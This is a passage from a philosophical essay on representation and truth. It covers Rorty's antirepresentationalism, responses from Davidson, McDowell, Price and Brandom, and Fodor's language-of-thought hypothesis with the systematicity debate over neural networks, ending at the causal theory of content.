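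Rorty's writings suggest he would reply that his target was never just certainty. Kant did not base knowledge on indubitable sense data, but he claimed to have found, by examining reason, the limits of what anyone can know. In his preface he ventured to say that he had solved every metaphysical problem or provided the key to it. Rorty's target was therefore broader than Morton allowed, though narrower than Rorty's opening pages suggest, since Kant left physics alone and Carnap gave up his translations. As Tartaglia notes, Rorty mostly used "epistemology" to mean the search for foundations. He had no good argument against other kinds of epistemology, such as inquiry into method from within.

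Such inquiry can be severe without claiming any authority of its own. In 2015 a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published experiments. Statistically significant results had been reported in 97 percent of the original studies, but appeared in only 36 percent of the repetitions. Working within their own field, the psychologists used statistical methods their colleagues already accepted to show that journals had been letting researchers make claims those methods did not support.

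Such a theory of knowledge can explain why small samples mislead, when to trust a witness, or how a hunch differs from an observation. It relies on psychology and statistics, so it can't certify them from outside, and a physicist may ignore it if its explanations turn out to be poor. Accepting it means giving up the claim that philosophy is a tribunal, but doesn't require giving up the idea that some beliefs get things right and that some ways of forming them do so more often than others.

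## Whether beliefs can get the world right without representing it

Most people would say that a belief gets things right when it matches the facts. The *correspondence theory of truth* turns this idea into a definition, by which a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. The traveler's belief that the bridge is open is false because there is no such fact. If the county reopens the bridge, the same belief will be true.

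Rorty opposed the correspondence theory of truth, but he accepted part of what makes it attractive. He agreed that the sentence "the bridge is closed" is true if and only if the bridge is closed. That rule mentions a bridge, but not facts or a relation of matching. A correspondence theorist adds that a relation between the sentence and the world explains why the sentence is true. On one version, "the bridge" refers to a particular structure, "is closed" applies to whatever is shut to traffic, and the sentence is true because "is closed" applies to that structure.

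### Comparing a belief with the world

Rorty objected that nobody can compare a belief with bare reality to see whether they match. A traveler who doubts the county's notice can drive to the river and look, but looking gives her another belief, that there is a barrier across the road. The skeptic about ideas used the same point to argue that we know nothing, whereas Rorty concluded that we were never seeking correspondence.

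Realists reply that what truth is and how we find it out are separate questions. When Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the number of hairs on his head was either odd or even. Someone who guesses that it was even has a true belief or a false one, though no one will learn which. If truth is correspondence, the guess corresponds to the facts or doesn't, even if no one compares them. The reply succeeds, because Rorty's objection shows only that correspondence is useless as a test of truth.

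Rorty then asked what use the concept of truth has. Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, quotes his maxim that what makes no difference to practice should make none to philosophy. A traveler who wants true beliefs about bridges reads the notice, calls the county and looks at the road, and she would do the same if she wanted justified beliefs. Rorty denied only that truth is a further goal that we could pursue other than by justifying our beliefs. He did not equate truth with justification, since the traveler's belief could be justified and still false, and the word "true" is useful for marking that possibility.

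Suppose two drivers have equally good evidence that their bridges are open, but only one gets across. A realist will say that she succeeded because her belief was true. Rorty could say that she succeeded because she believed the bridge was open and it was. For a single trip, his explanation seems to lose nothing by leaving out the word "true".

Rorty also made a worse argument in *The Contingency of Language*, an essay in the London Review of Books. He wrote that "the world is out there, but descriptions of the world are not." Only descriptions can be true or false, and people make them, so he concluded that truth is not out there either. But people also made the Celsius scale, and inventing it did not change the temperature outside. There would be no true sentences without sentences, but whether the sentence "there were mountains before there were people" is true depends on the mountains.

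### Davidson's closet

Rorty found better support in the work of Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who had studied Quine closely. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that nobody can make sense of the division between scheme and content. Many people draw this division when they think of a culture's or a period's concepts as a *scheme* that gives form to some raw *content*, such as experience or the world before anyone describes it. Different schemes might then yield different truths. Davidson called the division the third dogma of empiricism, after the two that Quine had attacked.

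Davidson held that two people share a conceptual scheme if they can translate each other's sentences, so a truly different scheme would need a language that we could not translate. But we would need a reason to count the untranslatable noises as a language. The usual answer is that they *organize* or *fit* the world or experience.

We can organize something only if it contains more than one thing. A person can organize the shoes and shirts in a closet, but if someone told her to leave those alone and organize the closet itself, she wouldn't know what to do. A language that organizes the world has to sort the things in it. We could recognize the sorting only if we could pick out many of the same things, and then we could translate much of the language. We could use the part we had translated to explain the words that had no equivalent in ours.

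A theory fits experience if it agrees with the evidence. A false theory can agree with all the evidence collected so far, so the relevant evidence has to be everything that anyone could ever observe. Davidson argued that a theory that agrees with all of this evidence is true, and that "fits the facts" adds nothing to "is true." An alternative scheme would therefore be a language whose sentences are mostly true but which we can't translate.

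He answered that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translating it. Here he relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each sentence *s*, a statement of the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* translates *s* into the language of the theory. "Schnee ist weiss," for example, is true if and only if snow is white. For an untranslatable sentence, we would have nothing to put in place of *p*.

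That leaves languages we can translate in part. Davidson imagined a man who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The man may have misjudged the mast, or he may use "yawl" to mean a ketch. If his eyesight is good and his view is clear, the second explanation is more likely. But to reason this way, we have to assume that he is right about most things, such as that there is a boat in front of him. Davidson called this assumption *charity* and held that interpreters must make it. If we took a speaker to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have failed to understand him. So we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

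This is a convincing account of how people interpret one another, but Davidson concluded too much from it. Thomas Nagel later asked readers to imagine people whose minds never develop past those of nine-year-olds. They could not translate a textbook on general relativity, but they would be wrong to infer that it was meaningless. *Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (2009) replies that Davidson treated every division between scheme and content as if it were Kant's, in which the content is wholly uninterpreted. Price's simpler worry is that we might not have had our concepts of color if we had had different eyes. That makes part of our thinking local to creatures like us, even if no one speaks an untranslatable language.

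### Only causes

Davidson thought he had left the idea of objective truth intact. He ended the lecture by saying that without the dualism we regain "unmediated touch with the familiar objects" that make our opinions true or false. Rorty concluded instead that if no scheme is separate from the world, we have nothing whose overall accuracy we could ask about, and realists and their opponents have nothing left to dispute. In Rorty's view, beliefs justify other beliefs, and the world causes some of them. He called his position *antirepresentationalism*, the view that representation of reality does not explain knowledge, truth or the success of language. He quoted Davidson's later remark that "Beliefs are true or false, but they represent nothing" in support of this position in *Pragmatism* (1998), his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

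Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes doesn't show that beliefs represent nothing. It counts against the idea of a language or mind facing raw content, but a bridge is one of Davidson's "familiar objects", not raw content. As Arnauld saw, we can say that the traveler's belief represents the bridge as open without supposing that anything stands between her and the bridge.

Rorty's encyclopedia entry suggests how he missed this. He distinguished two senses of "represent." In the weak sense, an earthworm or a thermostat contains representations because something inside it is responsible for how it reacts, but he thought it made little sense to ask whether they were accurate. In the strong sense, one can ask whether the most useful human description of the universe also accurately pictures it as it is in itself. The traveler's belief fits neither sense, because it is inaccurate and a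 call to the county is enough to show it. Even a thermostat can register 15 degrees in a room that is at 20, and an engineer can recalibrate it without any view about the universe in itself. The claim that minds contain states that represent the world requires only this ordinary kind of accuracy.

The South African philosopher John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), made a deeper objection to the view that the world only causes our beliefs. Sellars had asked how experience could justify a belief, but McDowell asked how, on Rorty's view, a belief could be *about* anything. A belief about a bridge must be correct or incorrect depending on how things are with the bridge, which McDowell calls being *answerable* to the world. Being caused by something does not make a belief answerable to it. If a blow to the head convinces a man that his brother is in Lisbon, his belief is not about the blow.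 If the bridge only caused the traveler's beliefs in the same way, she could adjust them until they agreed with one another, and nothing would make any of them about a bridge. McDowell's solution was that experience already has conceptual content, so what the traveler sees can be a reason for her belief as well as a cause of it.

In *The Very Idea of Human Answerability to the World*, Rorty (1998) first replied that McDowell had modeled all judgments on perceptual ones. "This is red" may seem to answer to something out there, but it's harder to say what "we ought to love one another" or "there are many transfinite cardinals" would answer to. This is a fair warning against generalizing from perceptual judgments, but it doesn't show that "the bridge is closed" fails to answer to the world, since that judgment is clearly about something out there.

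Rorty also denied that we can make useful sense of the idea that the world, by its own nature, rationally constrains which vocabulary we use to deal with it. On his view, we answer to other people. The barrier causes the traveler to say "the bridge is closed," and her passengers, who have learned the same language, hold her to what she has said. Davidson's later work offered a way to get from this to an account of what a person's thoughts are about. He held that this depends on a triangle of speaker, interpreter and the world they share. The interpreter notices that the traveler says "closed" when a barrier is across the road, responds to the same barrier himself, and so takes her words to be about it.

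This is the best answer available to Rorty, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that our relations to the world are only causal. The light from the barrier, the barrier itself and the county's decision to put it there all help to cause what the traveler says. To pick out the one she is talking about, the interpreter has to ask what would make her mostly right, and being right about something is different from being caused to speak by it.

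### What Rorty conceded in 2000

The philosopher Bjørn Ramberg put a version of this point to Rorty in a paper for the volume *Rorty and His Critics* (2000). Rorty had long complained that Davidson gave too much importance to truth and to talk of beliefs and intentions. He saw no reason to treat that talk as more than one vocabulary among many. Rydenfelt (2026) sets out Ramberg's answer in *Remnants of Representationalism*. To treat the traveler as *saying* something about the bridge, and not just making a noise when she sees it, we have to treat her as someone who can make mistakes and who therefore also knows some truths. Someone who applied such norms to no one could not regard anyone, even a physicist, as describing anything. Talk of error and truth is therefore not optional in the way that the vocabulary of chess or chemistry is. In *The Irruption of Words and the Voice of the Dead*,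 Penelas (2026) concludes that Rorty could accept that our words have a more than causal relation to the world, and that we get things right, without giving up his antirepresentationalism.

Rorty agreed. He said he had been mistaken to go from criticizing the definition of truth as accurate representation of reality's intrinsic nature to denying that "true statements get things right" (p. 374). He also accepted that the vocabulary we use to hold one another to norms is inescapable.

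He kept much of his earlier position, including his rejection of the definition of truth he had been criticizing. He held that what we talk about depends on what is useful to talk about, and that most of what we then say about it is right. He continued to deny that there is a search for truth distinct from the search for happiness, by which he meant getting more of the things for which we keep inventing new vocabularies (p. 376). He maintained that talk of positrons and talk of Zeus pick out different patterns in the world, that neither pattern is more real, and that they differ only in how useful it is to attend to them.

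On the revised view, people have words like "bridge" and "closed" because they need to cross rivers, and given those words, the traveler was wrong about the bridge at breakfast but right at the barrier. Huetter-Almerigi argues in *Two Forms of Realism* that Rorty substantively revised his view rather than just clarifying it, though he kept what mattered most to him, the refusal to treat reality as an authority to which people must submit. That seems correct, since before 2000 Rorty had no comfortable way to say that the traveler's second belief got the bridge right.

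The revised view depends on separating vocabularies, which we choose because they are useful, from theories, which we state within a vocabulary and test against evidence. Rydenfelt argues that nobody can draw this line, for much the same reason that Quine could not find one between analytic and synthetic statements. Quine had criticized Carnap for letting practical considerations decide which language to adopt while evidence decided which statements to accept in it. Quine thought both kinds of consideration bear on everything we believe. In an example Rorty also uses, Quine said that people posit both Homer's gods and physical objects to make sense of experience, but he called believing in the gods a scientific error because physical objects have done this better. If Quine is right, finding that talk of Zeus is no longer useful is itself evidence against the theory that Zeus throws thunderbolts.

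The history of chemistry gives Rydenfelt a good example. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. But metals get heavier when they burn. Antoine Lavoisier explained the extra weight by saying that they take in a part of the air that he named oxygen. It is hard to say whether chemists then gave up a vocabulary or a theory, but in either case they did so because of the weight measurements.

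Evidence seems unable to settle some choices of vocabulary, since no experiment could show that miles are mistaken and kilometers correct. But Rorty needed the distinction to hold for talk of Zeus and positrons, where it fails. Without it, he can't say both that astronomers get most things right about what they discuss and that only human happiness separates their discussion from an astrologer's. Rydenfelt wants a more thorough pragmatism, in which we test even claims about good and wrong by what follows from them in experience, rather than a return to accurate representation.

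### Price: two jobs for one word

Huw Price, an Australian philosopher who shares many of Rorty's views, thinks Rorty was wrong that truth makes no practical difference. Price calls truth "the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another." He first gave the argument at a 1999 workshop that Rorty attended. If people criticized one another only for being insincere or lacking good grounds, two speakers who were sincere and had good grounds could contradict each other without either breaking a rule. One might have read yesterday's notice and say that a bridge is open, while the other has read today's and says that it is closed. They would have no more reason to argue than two diners who order different soups. Actual people would assume that at least one of them was wrong and compare notices.

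People argue about who built the bridge even when nothing depends on the answer, so it would not be enough for Rorty to say that two people sharing a car will want to agree on a route anyway. He did answer Price by appealing to Davidson, but Price thinks the appeal backfired. Davidson held that no one can have beliefs without some notion of being mistaken, and if he is right, it is hard to see how that notion could make no difference.

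None of this requires correspondence, and Price doesn't want to bring it back. He proposes instead that philosophers have used "representation" for two different things, which he calls *e-representation* and *i-representation* in a lecture published in a volume by Price, Blackburn and colleagues. A state e-represents something in the environment if the two are correlated. A state i-represents if it has a position in a network of inferences or functions. He recommends that we stop looking for one account of both.

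Suppose a sensor on the barrier turns on a red lamp in an office whenever the barrier is down. The lamp e-represents the barrier's position, but it has no i-representational role because the lamp does not reason. The traveler's judgment that the bridge is closed does have an i-representational role, because it follows from what the notice says, rules out her crossing by noon, and, together with her wish to reach the town, gives her a reason to turn around. If she also judges that closing the bridge was unfair, that judgment has a place in her reasoning too, though it may not correlate with anything in the environment.

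An older example of Price's shows why he distinguishes the two. People say "that's red" when their visual systems are in a certain state, but they aren't talking about their visual systems. So knowing the conditions under which people make a remark isn't enough to know what it means. Capps (2014), in *Radical Pragmatism*, describes Price as mostly rejecting the external kind of representation. But Price is objecting to the idea that it explains what statements in general mean, and he can still accept its use in biology or engineering.

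Price's distinction removes much of the apparent conflict between Rorty and people who study brains or instruments, but it doesn't explain how the two properties work together. The traveler's judgment has both, and that is no accident. If her judgments about bridges kept their place in her reasoning but no longer varied with the state of any bridge, she could reason flawlessly and still end up in the river. Correlation also doesn't account for error. When the lamp stays on after the barrier has gone up, it is no longer correlated with the barrier. To call it *wrong*, we need some further fact, such as what the county installed it to do.

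### Brandom: keeping score

Brandom, who was Rorty's student, hopes to explain representation itself in other terms. *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* (Brandom, 2026) begins with what a person does in making a claim. When the traveler says "the bridge is closed," she takes on a *commitment* to that claim and to whatever follows from it, for instance that nobody can drive across. She may not also claim that the bridge is open. She is *entitled* to the claim if she can justify it, perhaps by pointing to the barrier. Her listeners keep track of what she and everyone else are committed and entitled to, much as players keep score, and they understand her remark if they know how it changes the score.

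Brandom has not relied on representation so far, and he introduces it to explain how people with different beliefs can communicate. What follows from a claim depends on what else one believes. A Zoroastrian draws conclusions about the sun that an astronomer would not, so the two may mean different things by "sun." They can still talk to each other because both are talking about the sun. On Brandom's view, people need to speak of what a claim is *about* because they use one another's claims as reasons while holding different beliefs.

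Suppose the traveler says, "The bridge my grandfather built is closed." Her passenger knows that she means the bridge on Route 9 and that her grandfather did not build it. He could report that she believes *that* the bridge her grandfather built is closed, which uses words she would accept. Or he could report that she believes *of* the bridge on Route 9 that it is closed. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom argued that ordinary language expresses representation through the second kind of report. The passenger attributes to her the commitment that the bridge is closed, but he takes responsibility himself for identifying it as the bridge on Route 9. He can then use her claim to plan his own route, even though she is wrong about who built the bridge.

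Brandom's scorekeeping account explains, better than anything in Rorty, why people who disagree need the notion of aboutness. It is less clear that it explains how they could all be wrong. If everyone in a county believes that a bridge is sound when it is about to collapse, every scorekeeper is mistaken. Brandom can say that each of them distinguishes what people *take* to be correct from what *is* correct, since each keeps separate accounts of what others believe and what he himself accepts. But each draws that distinction from his own position, and the girders are rusting whatever anyone accepts. *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* argues that scorekeeping is not enough, and that Brandom needs the *conceptual realism* of his later work. On that view, facts themselves stand in relations of consequence and incompatibility, whatever anyone says. If a bridge's rusted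 girders mean that it can't carry forty tons, a person who claims that it can is contradicting the facts about the bridge as well as her more cautious neighbors.

Rorty never accepted Brandom's version of objectivity, though he accepted Ramberg's in the same volume. Many readers have found this puzzling because the two versions are so similar. Huetter-Almerigi argues that Rorty chose as he did because Brandom's version still relies on a division between scheme and content, while Ramberg's does not.

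Brandom limits his account to *sapience*, the ability to act and think for reasons, which he distinguishes from the wakeful awareness that people share with cats. Malcolm's dog, barking up the wrong tree, has undertaken no commitments and keeps no score. If it nonetheless has an inner state that represents the cat as being in the oak, the content of that state must come from something other than the giving and asking for reasons.

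## Inner symbols in cognitive science, and why Rorty did not reject them

Psychologists often explain animal behavior by inner states like the one Malcolm's dog may have. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way using *cognitive maps*, inner states that represent where things are. Most psychologists then were behaviorists, who wanted to explain behavior without such states, and they scorned the idea. By 1975 psychology had changed so much that the American philosopher Jerry Fodor could argue in *The Language of Thought* that the best theories of perception, decision and language already assumed inner representations. He set out to say what those representations must be like.

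Fodor's answer starts from the representational theory's account of belief as a relation to an inner representation. Philosophers who discuss his theory speak of a "belief box," which is a name for the role that beliefs play in reasoning and action, not a place in the brain. The theory then says that

a person believes that *p* if and only if her belief box contains a representation that means that *p*.

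Desires and fears have boxes of their own. Fodor added that the representations are built like sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of an inner word that denotes whales and another that denotes mammals, which can together form an inner sentence meaning that whales are mammals. The sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its words and how they are combined. Fodor's followers call this inner language *Mentalese*. William of Ockham had worked out a similar theory by about 1323.

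Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few had an inner sentence saying so before someone asked. Fodor therefore restricted the theory to beliefs that play a part in someone's reasoning. Dennett raised a harder case, in which a programmer told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped to predict the program's moves, though the program contained no such statement. Fodor's defenders reply that the program represents the positions of the pieces, and that its tendency to bring the queen out early results from the rules it applies to them. A system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it. The reply works, but it implies that much of what we ordinarily call belief is not a relation to an inner sentence.

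### An inference by shape alone

Fodor also held that thinking consists of operations on inner sentences, and that these operations respond only to the sentences' form. Consider a machine that reads and writes marks on a tape. The tape has two lines:

■ → ▲

■

The machine looks for a line with an arrow in it and copies whatever is to the left of the arrow. It then searches the tape for another line that matches the copy exactly. If it finds one, it starts a new line and writes whatever is to the right of the arrow, which here is ▲. The machine never uses any information about what the marks mean.

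Let ■ mean that the bridge is open and ▲ that the traveler will arrive by noon. Let a line with an arrow be false when its left side is true and its right side is false, and true otherwise. Suppose both original lines are true. If ▲ were false, the first line would have a true left side and a false right side, which would make it false. But we supposed it was true, so ▲ must be true. The same proof works if ■ means that Moby Dick is a whale and ▲ that he is a mammal. So a machine that responds only to shapes can be relied on never to go from truths to a falsehood.

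The machine can still derive a falsehood from a falsehood, since it will write ▲ even if the bridge is closed. The proof also depends on what the arrow means. If the arrow meant "or," both lines could be true while the traveler sat in traffic until three. A person, evolution or learning has to fit the rule to the meaning.

In English, form and meaning can fail to match. A rule that shortens "P and Q" to "Q" takes us from "the flag is red, white and blue" to "the flag is blue," which does not follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention this example in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, their 1988 attack on neural networks as models of thought, and conclude that either English is not the language of thought or the relation between form and meaning is subtler in English than in standard logic.

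Fodor used the machine to answer an old question about how a physical thing can be rational. Its parts obey physical laws, yet its successive states make sense as reasoning. Critics worry that, on this answer, meaning has no effect on what the machine does, since it would have written ▲ whatever ■ meant. Similarly, Dretske's picture of a horse covered the hole in the wall equally well whatever it depicted. Some philosophers respond that the meaning of a logical symbol like the arrow does influence what the machine does, even if the meaning of ■ does not. Fodor tried for years to show that meaning matters under his theory, but few were satisfied.

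### Whoever can think that John loves Mary

Fodor's first argument was that good psychology already used inner symbols. He also argued from what he called the *productivity* of thought. A person who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on without any obvious limit except memory and patience. A finite stock of inner words, with rules for combining them, would explain this.

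David Rumelhart and James McClelland, leading advocates of neural networks, doubted that people have any such unlimited ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with a line in the style of "The House That Jack Built" that has even more clauses but that a small child can follow. Still, they did not want their argument to depend on an ability that nobody exercises in full, so they relied mainly on *systematicity*.

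People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone could memorize the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals aren't either, and bet that nobody would find a species that could learn to pick the picture with a square larger than a triangle but not the one with a triangle larger than a square. If the two thoughts contain the same inner words in a different order, we should expect anyone who can think one to be able to think the other. Reasoning shows the same pattern. If the machine with the tape can draw its inference about bridges, it can also draw it about whales.

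A neural network, in the simple form Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, consists of units that excite or inhibit one another through connections of varying strength. A network can infer *A* from *A and B* because activity in one unit causes activity in another. If we label these units "*A and B*" and "*A*," the first label contains the second, but the units themselves are separate, and the network would run the same way under any other labels. So a designer can build a network that represents John's loving Mary and has no way to represent Mary's loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that one can also build a network that represents both. They objected that *connectionism*, the view that the mind is such a network, doesn't explain why every mind we meet can represent both.

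Kenneth Aizawa argued that this complaint also applies to symbol systems. As *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, he described a symbol-using machine with words for John, Mary and loving that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Sentence-like symbols therefore don't guarantee systematicity. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) replies that such a machine needs an extra rule to keep Mary out of the first position, whereas a symbol system without special restrictions is systematic by default. The reply is fair, but it replaces a guarantee with a preference for simpler rules. A connectionist could likewise say that a network trained in a world where the same people both love and are loved would need something extra to treat the two thoughts differently.

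### Structure without parts

Paul Smolensky gave the best connectionist reply, showing how a pattern of activity can have structure without containing its constituents as separate pieces. Suppose a network represents John by the numbers (1, 2) and Mary by (3, 1), and represents the lover's role by (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved's by (0.8, −0.6). To put John in the lover's role, it multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives a two-by-two table. It does the same for Mary as the beloved, then adds the two tables. The result has 3 and −1 in the top row and 2 and 1 in the bottom row.

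None of those four numbers belongs to John. But the network can find out who the lover is by multiplying each row by the numbers for that role:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

That gives (1, 2), which represents John. A network that can build this table can use the same operation to build the one for "Mary loves John".

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that constituents which aren't physically present can't cause anything, so they can't explain how a mind reasons. David Chalmers and others disagreed, arguing that networks can operate directly on such patterns in ways that respect their structure. Murat Aydede thought instead that Smolensky's kind of structure might be another way for a brain to realize a language of thought. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, posed a dilemma for connectionists, who either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by building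 a language of thought out of units and connections. Smolensky's network makes the second option much less embarrassing than it sounds, because a language of thought whose words are not parts of its sentences is very different from marks on a tape.

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met the challenge with a standard network and the right training. They taught it many small artificial languages in which some nonsense words stand for colored discs and others for operations on them. In the main test language, one operation repeats a disc three times, another puts a disc of one color between two of another, and a third swaps two sequences. One color word appeared only by itself in the examples, and the network then had to use it in new combinations.

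Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same network on 100 new strings from the test language. It got 51 right however the words were paired with colors, 25 wrong every time, and 24 right only for some pairings. On one string, its accuracy was 62 percent when green was the new color and 16 percent when yellow was. It could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range it was trained on, but not once or nine times. When they left four out of the training, a new network could not reliably learn a word for repeating something four times.

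These strange failures are strong evidence against the claim that Lake and Baroni's network is systematic. But the network was small and had learned one kind of task, so we can infer little from its failures about large language models. Goodale and Mascarenhas also did not test people on the new strings, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. Their deeper objection is that even perfect performance would show only that a network is systematic, which would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why minds are systematic.

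Others have questioned whether people are as systematic as Fodor thought. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that people rely on shortcuts that depart from the symbolic ideal, and that networks capture these departures better than purely symbolic models do. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which large language models matched how people learn rules from examples more closely than symbolic models did, even though the symbolic models had logical concepts built in. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), however, argues that networks still lack human-like systematicity.

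In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) argues that what is known about neurons rules out Fodor's original version, because neurons do not process strings of digital symbols. He argues that the evidence best supports a weaker thesis, that some neural representations mirror some of the structure of language. This seems the most reasonable conclusion, since systematicity is good evidence that thoughts have structure but much weaker evidence that they are sentences.

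The two sides in this dispute disagree about how representations are built, not about whether minds contain states that represent the world. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that most connectionists also describe the states of their networks by what they represent.

### What Rorty allowed

Some of Rorty's allies wanted to stop this kind of psychology before it started. Malcolm called cognitive processes and structures a myth. He argued that if a woman recognizes a dog by comparing it with an inner model, she must also recognize that the two match, which would require another model.

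On pages 230 to 256 of *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, Rorty sided with the psychologists. The regress threatens the view that the inner model gives the woman her reason for believing that the animal is a dog, but not an account of what goes on in her head when she recognizes one. The machine with the tape compares two marks in its third step without anyone having to recognize that they match. Rorty saw nothing wrong with treating patterns in the nervous system as if they were beliefs or inferences if that helped psychologists explain what people do, and he left it to them to find out whether it did.

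Rorty held that Fodor's inner representations have nothing to do with the mirror picture, in which a thinker examines her representations to learn which beliefs she may trust. No one does this with Mentalese. A traveler who wonders whether a bridge is open calls the county. She would not know how to consult the Mentalese sentence that encodes her belief. For Rorty, the error begins when someone infers what we ought to believe from a model of how the mind works. If psychologists found that everyone's brain represents space as Euclidean, it would not follow that space is Euclidean, and since Einstein physicists have had good reason to think that it is not exactly so.

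That is right about geometry but too broad as a general rule. Drivers in fog tend to think the car ahead is farther away than it is. A driver who learns this from a psychologist ought to believe that the car is closer than it looks. Rorty could answer that the psychologist found the error by measuring the road, so the advice rests on the measurements and not on a model of the mind alone. But then psychology can help us decide what to believe as long as it draws on other knowledge, and Rorty should have objected only to the claim that it can do so without any.

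### The argument from successful behavior

Rorty also thought that the skeptic's question of how well our inner representations represent reality does not apply to Fodor's theory. He was right about the question as the skeptic means it. But psychologists routinely ask how accurate these representations are in a more ordinary sense, and the answers seem to explain something.

In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues taught rats to reach food by a roundabout path from a circular table. They then blocked that path and opened eighteen others, which fanned out from the table in different directions. The rats chose the path that pointed to where the food had been more often than any other, with 36 percent taking it. This suggests that they used a mental map, but it is not conclusive, because a lamp had been shining near the food and the rats may have headed for the light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of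 Philosophy reports that later evidence from behavior and the brain has convinced nearly everyone that mammals navigate by representing the layout of their surroundings.

Suppose a rat's map puts the food at *m*, and the food is actually at *f*. The rat runs toward *m*, so the map's content explains which way it runs, wherever the food is. To explain why the rat succeeds in getting the food, we also need to know that the map is accurate, as measured by the distance between *m* and *f*.

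Rorty answered this kind of argument in the case of the two drivers. Here, we can say that the rat's map put the food by the window and the food was by the window, without using the word "accurate." That is enough to explain one rat's success on one afternoon. But a psychologist wants to explain why some rats regularly do better than others, with food in many places, and the list of such statements has no end. In all the successes, *m* was close to *f*. Rorty might accept "accurate" as a convenient way to summarize the list, but the word does more than that because accuracy comes in degrees. We can predict that a rat will search only briefly if its map is off by ten centimeters, and that it will go hungry if the map is off by two meters.

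A pragmatist may suspect that the explanation is circular. If "accurate" only meant "leads to success," saying that rats succeed because their maps are accurate would be like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it is a sleeping pill. The argument needs evidence about the map that is independent of the success it is supposed to explain. Some can come from a rat that learned a room while looking for food and later finds water there by a route it has never taken, and more can come from recordings of its brain activity.

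An animal's success also depends on more than accuracy. A rat whose map is wrong may still find the food if its sense of direction is off by the same amount the other way. A mouse that flees from every rustle may live longer than one that waits to be sure, even though the rustle is usually just the wind.

The main point still holds despite these qualifications, and it counts against Rorty's antirepresentationalism. If a traveler's beliefs about roads guide her as a rat's map guides the rat, then the accuracy of those beliefs helps explain why she arrives. But this does not support the mirror picture, because the psychologist finds *f* with a tape measure and relies on ordinary knowledge of the room to judge the map.

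### A cooler view of cognitive science

Rorty's later remarks on cognitive science are less friendly. In *Naturalized Epistemology and Norms*, published after his death, Rorty (2020) replied to Goldman and Fodor that psychology has very little to contribute to the theory of knowledge, and that even this is not much use because the theory of knowledge is not much use either. The publisher's description of his *Philosophy as Cultural Politics* (2007) lists "the irrelevance of cognitive science to philosophy" among its topics. So far, this is his 1979 view, stated more harshly. He had always denied that a model of the mind could do philosophy's old job.

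Rorty had earlier left the science itself to the scientists, but he made a prediction about it in a comment published by the philosopher Teed Rockwell. He doubted that cognitive science was more than "an awkward place-holder for neurology," and guessed that when neurology matures, notions like cognition will "dry up and blow away."

His 2004 essay *The Brain as Hardware, Culture as Software* gives a reason for the change. Rorty contrasts people who hope to understand mind and language by taking them apart, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Wittgenstein, Davidson and Brandom, who treat them as social skills. He sides with Wittgenstein's group. In *Against Unity*, he had endorsed Putnam's comparison of the mind to a computer's software, because a computer is much easier to predict from its program than from its circuits. If culture is the software, a program inside each head has much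 less to do. Rorty was not hostile to the science of human beings in general, and in *Philosophy-envy* (2004) he expected biologists to find the genetic factor in perfect pitch.

Social skills may well be the right level at which to explain why a traveler keeps her promises or trusts the county's website, but they can't explain how a rat crosses a room. Neurology also hasn't developed as Rorty guessed. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place, and O'Keefe later described them as part of a cognitive map.

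## What fixes the content of a representation

Neuroscientists say that O'Keefe's cells represent places. But the same cells fire when certain patterns of light reach the rat's eyes, so something must determine that they represent the place rather than the light. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) calls the idea that thinking is the processing of representations one of the most important discoveries of the twentieth century, but admits that philosophers have no agreed account of how representations get their content.

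The word "cow" is about cows because English speakers use it to make one another think of cows. Nobody uses a rat's brain cells that way, and if somebody did, we would still have to ask how that person's thoughts came to be about anything. Philosophers who want to explain content rather than drop it from psychology have therefore tried to build it from things that don't already involve meaning, such as causes, biological functions and shared structure.

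### A horse on a dark night

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose that a certain state, X, occurs in a farmer's brain when she sees a cow. On this proposal,

X represents cows if and only if cows cause X.

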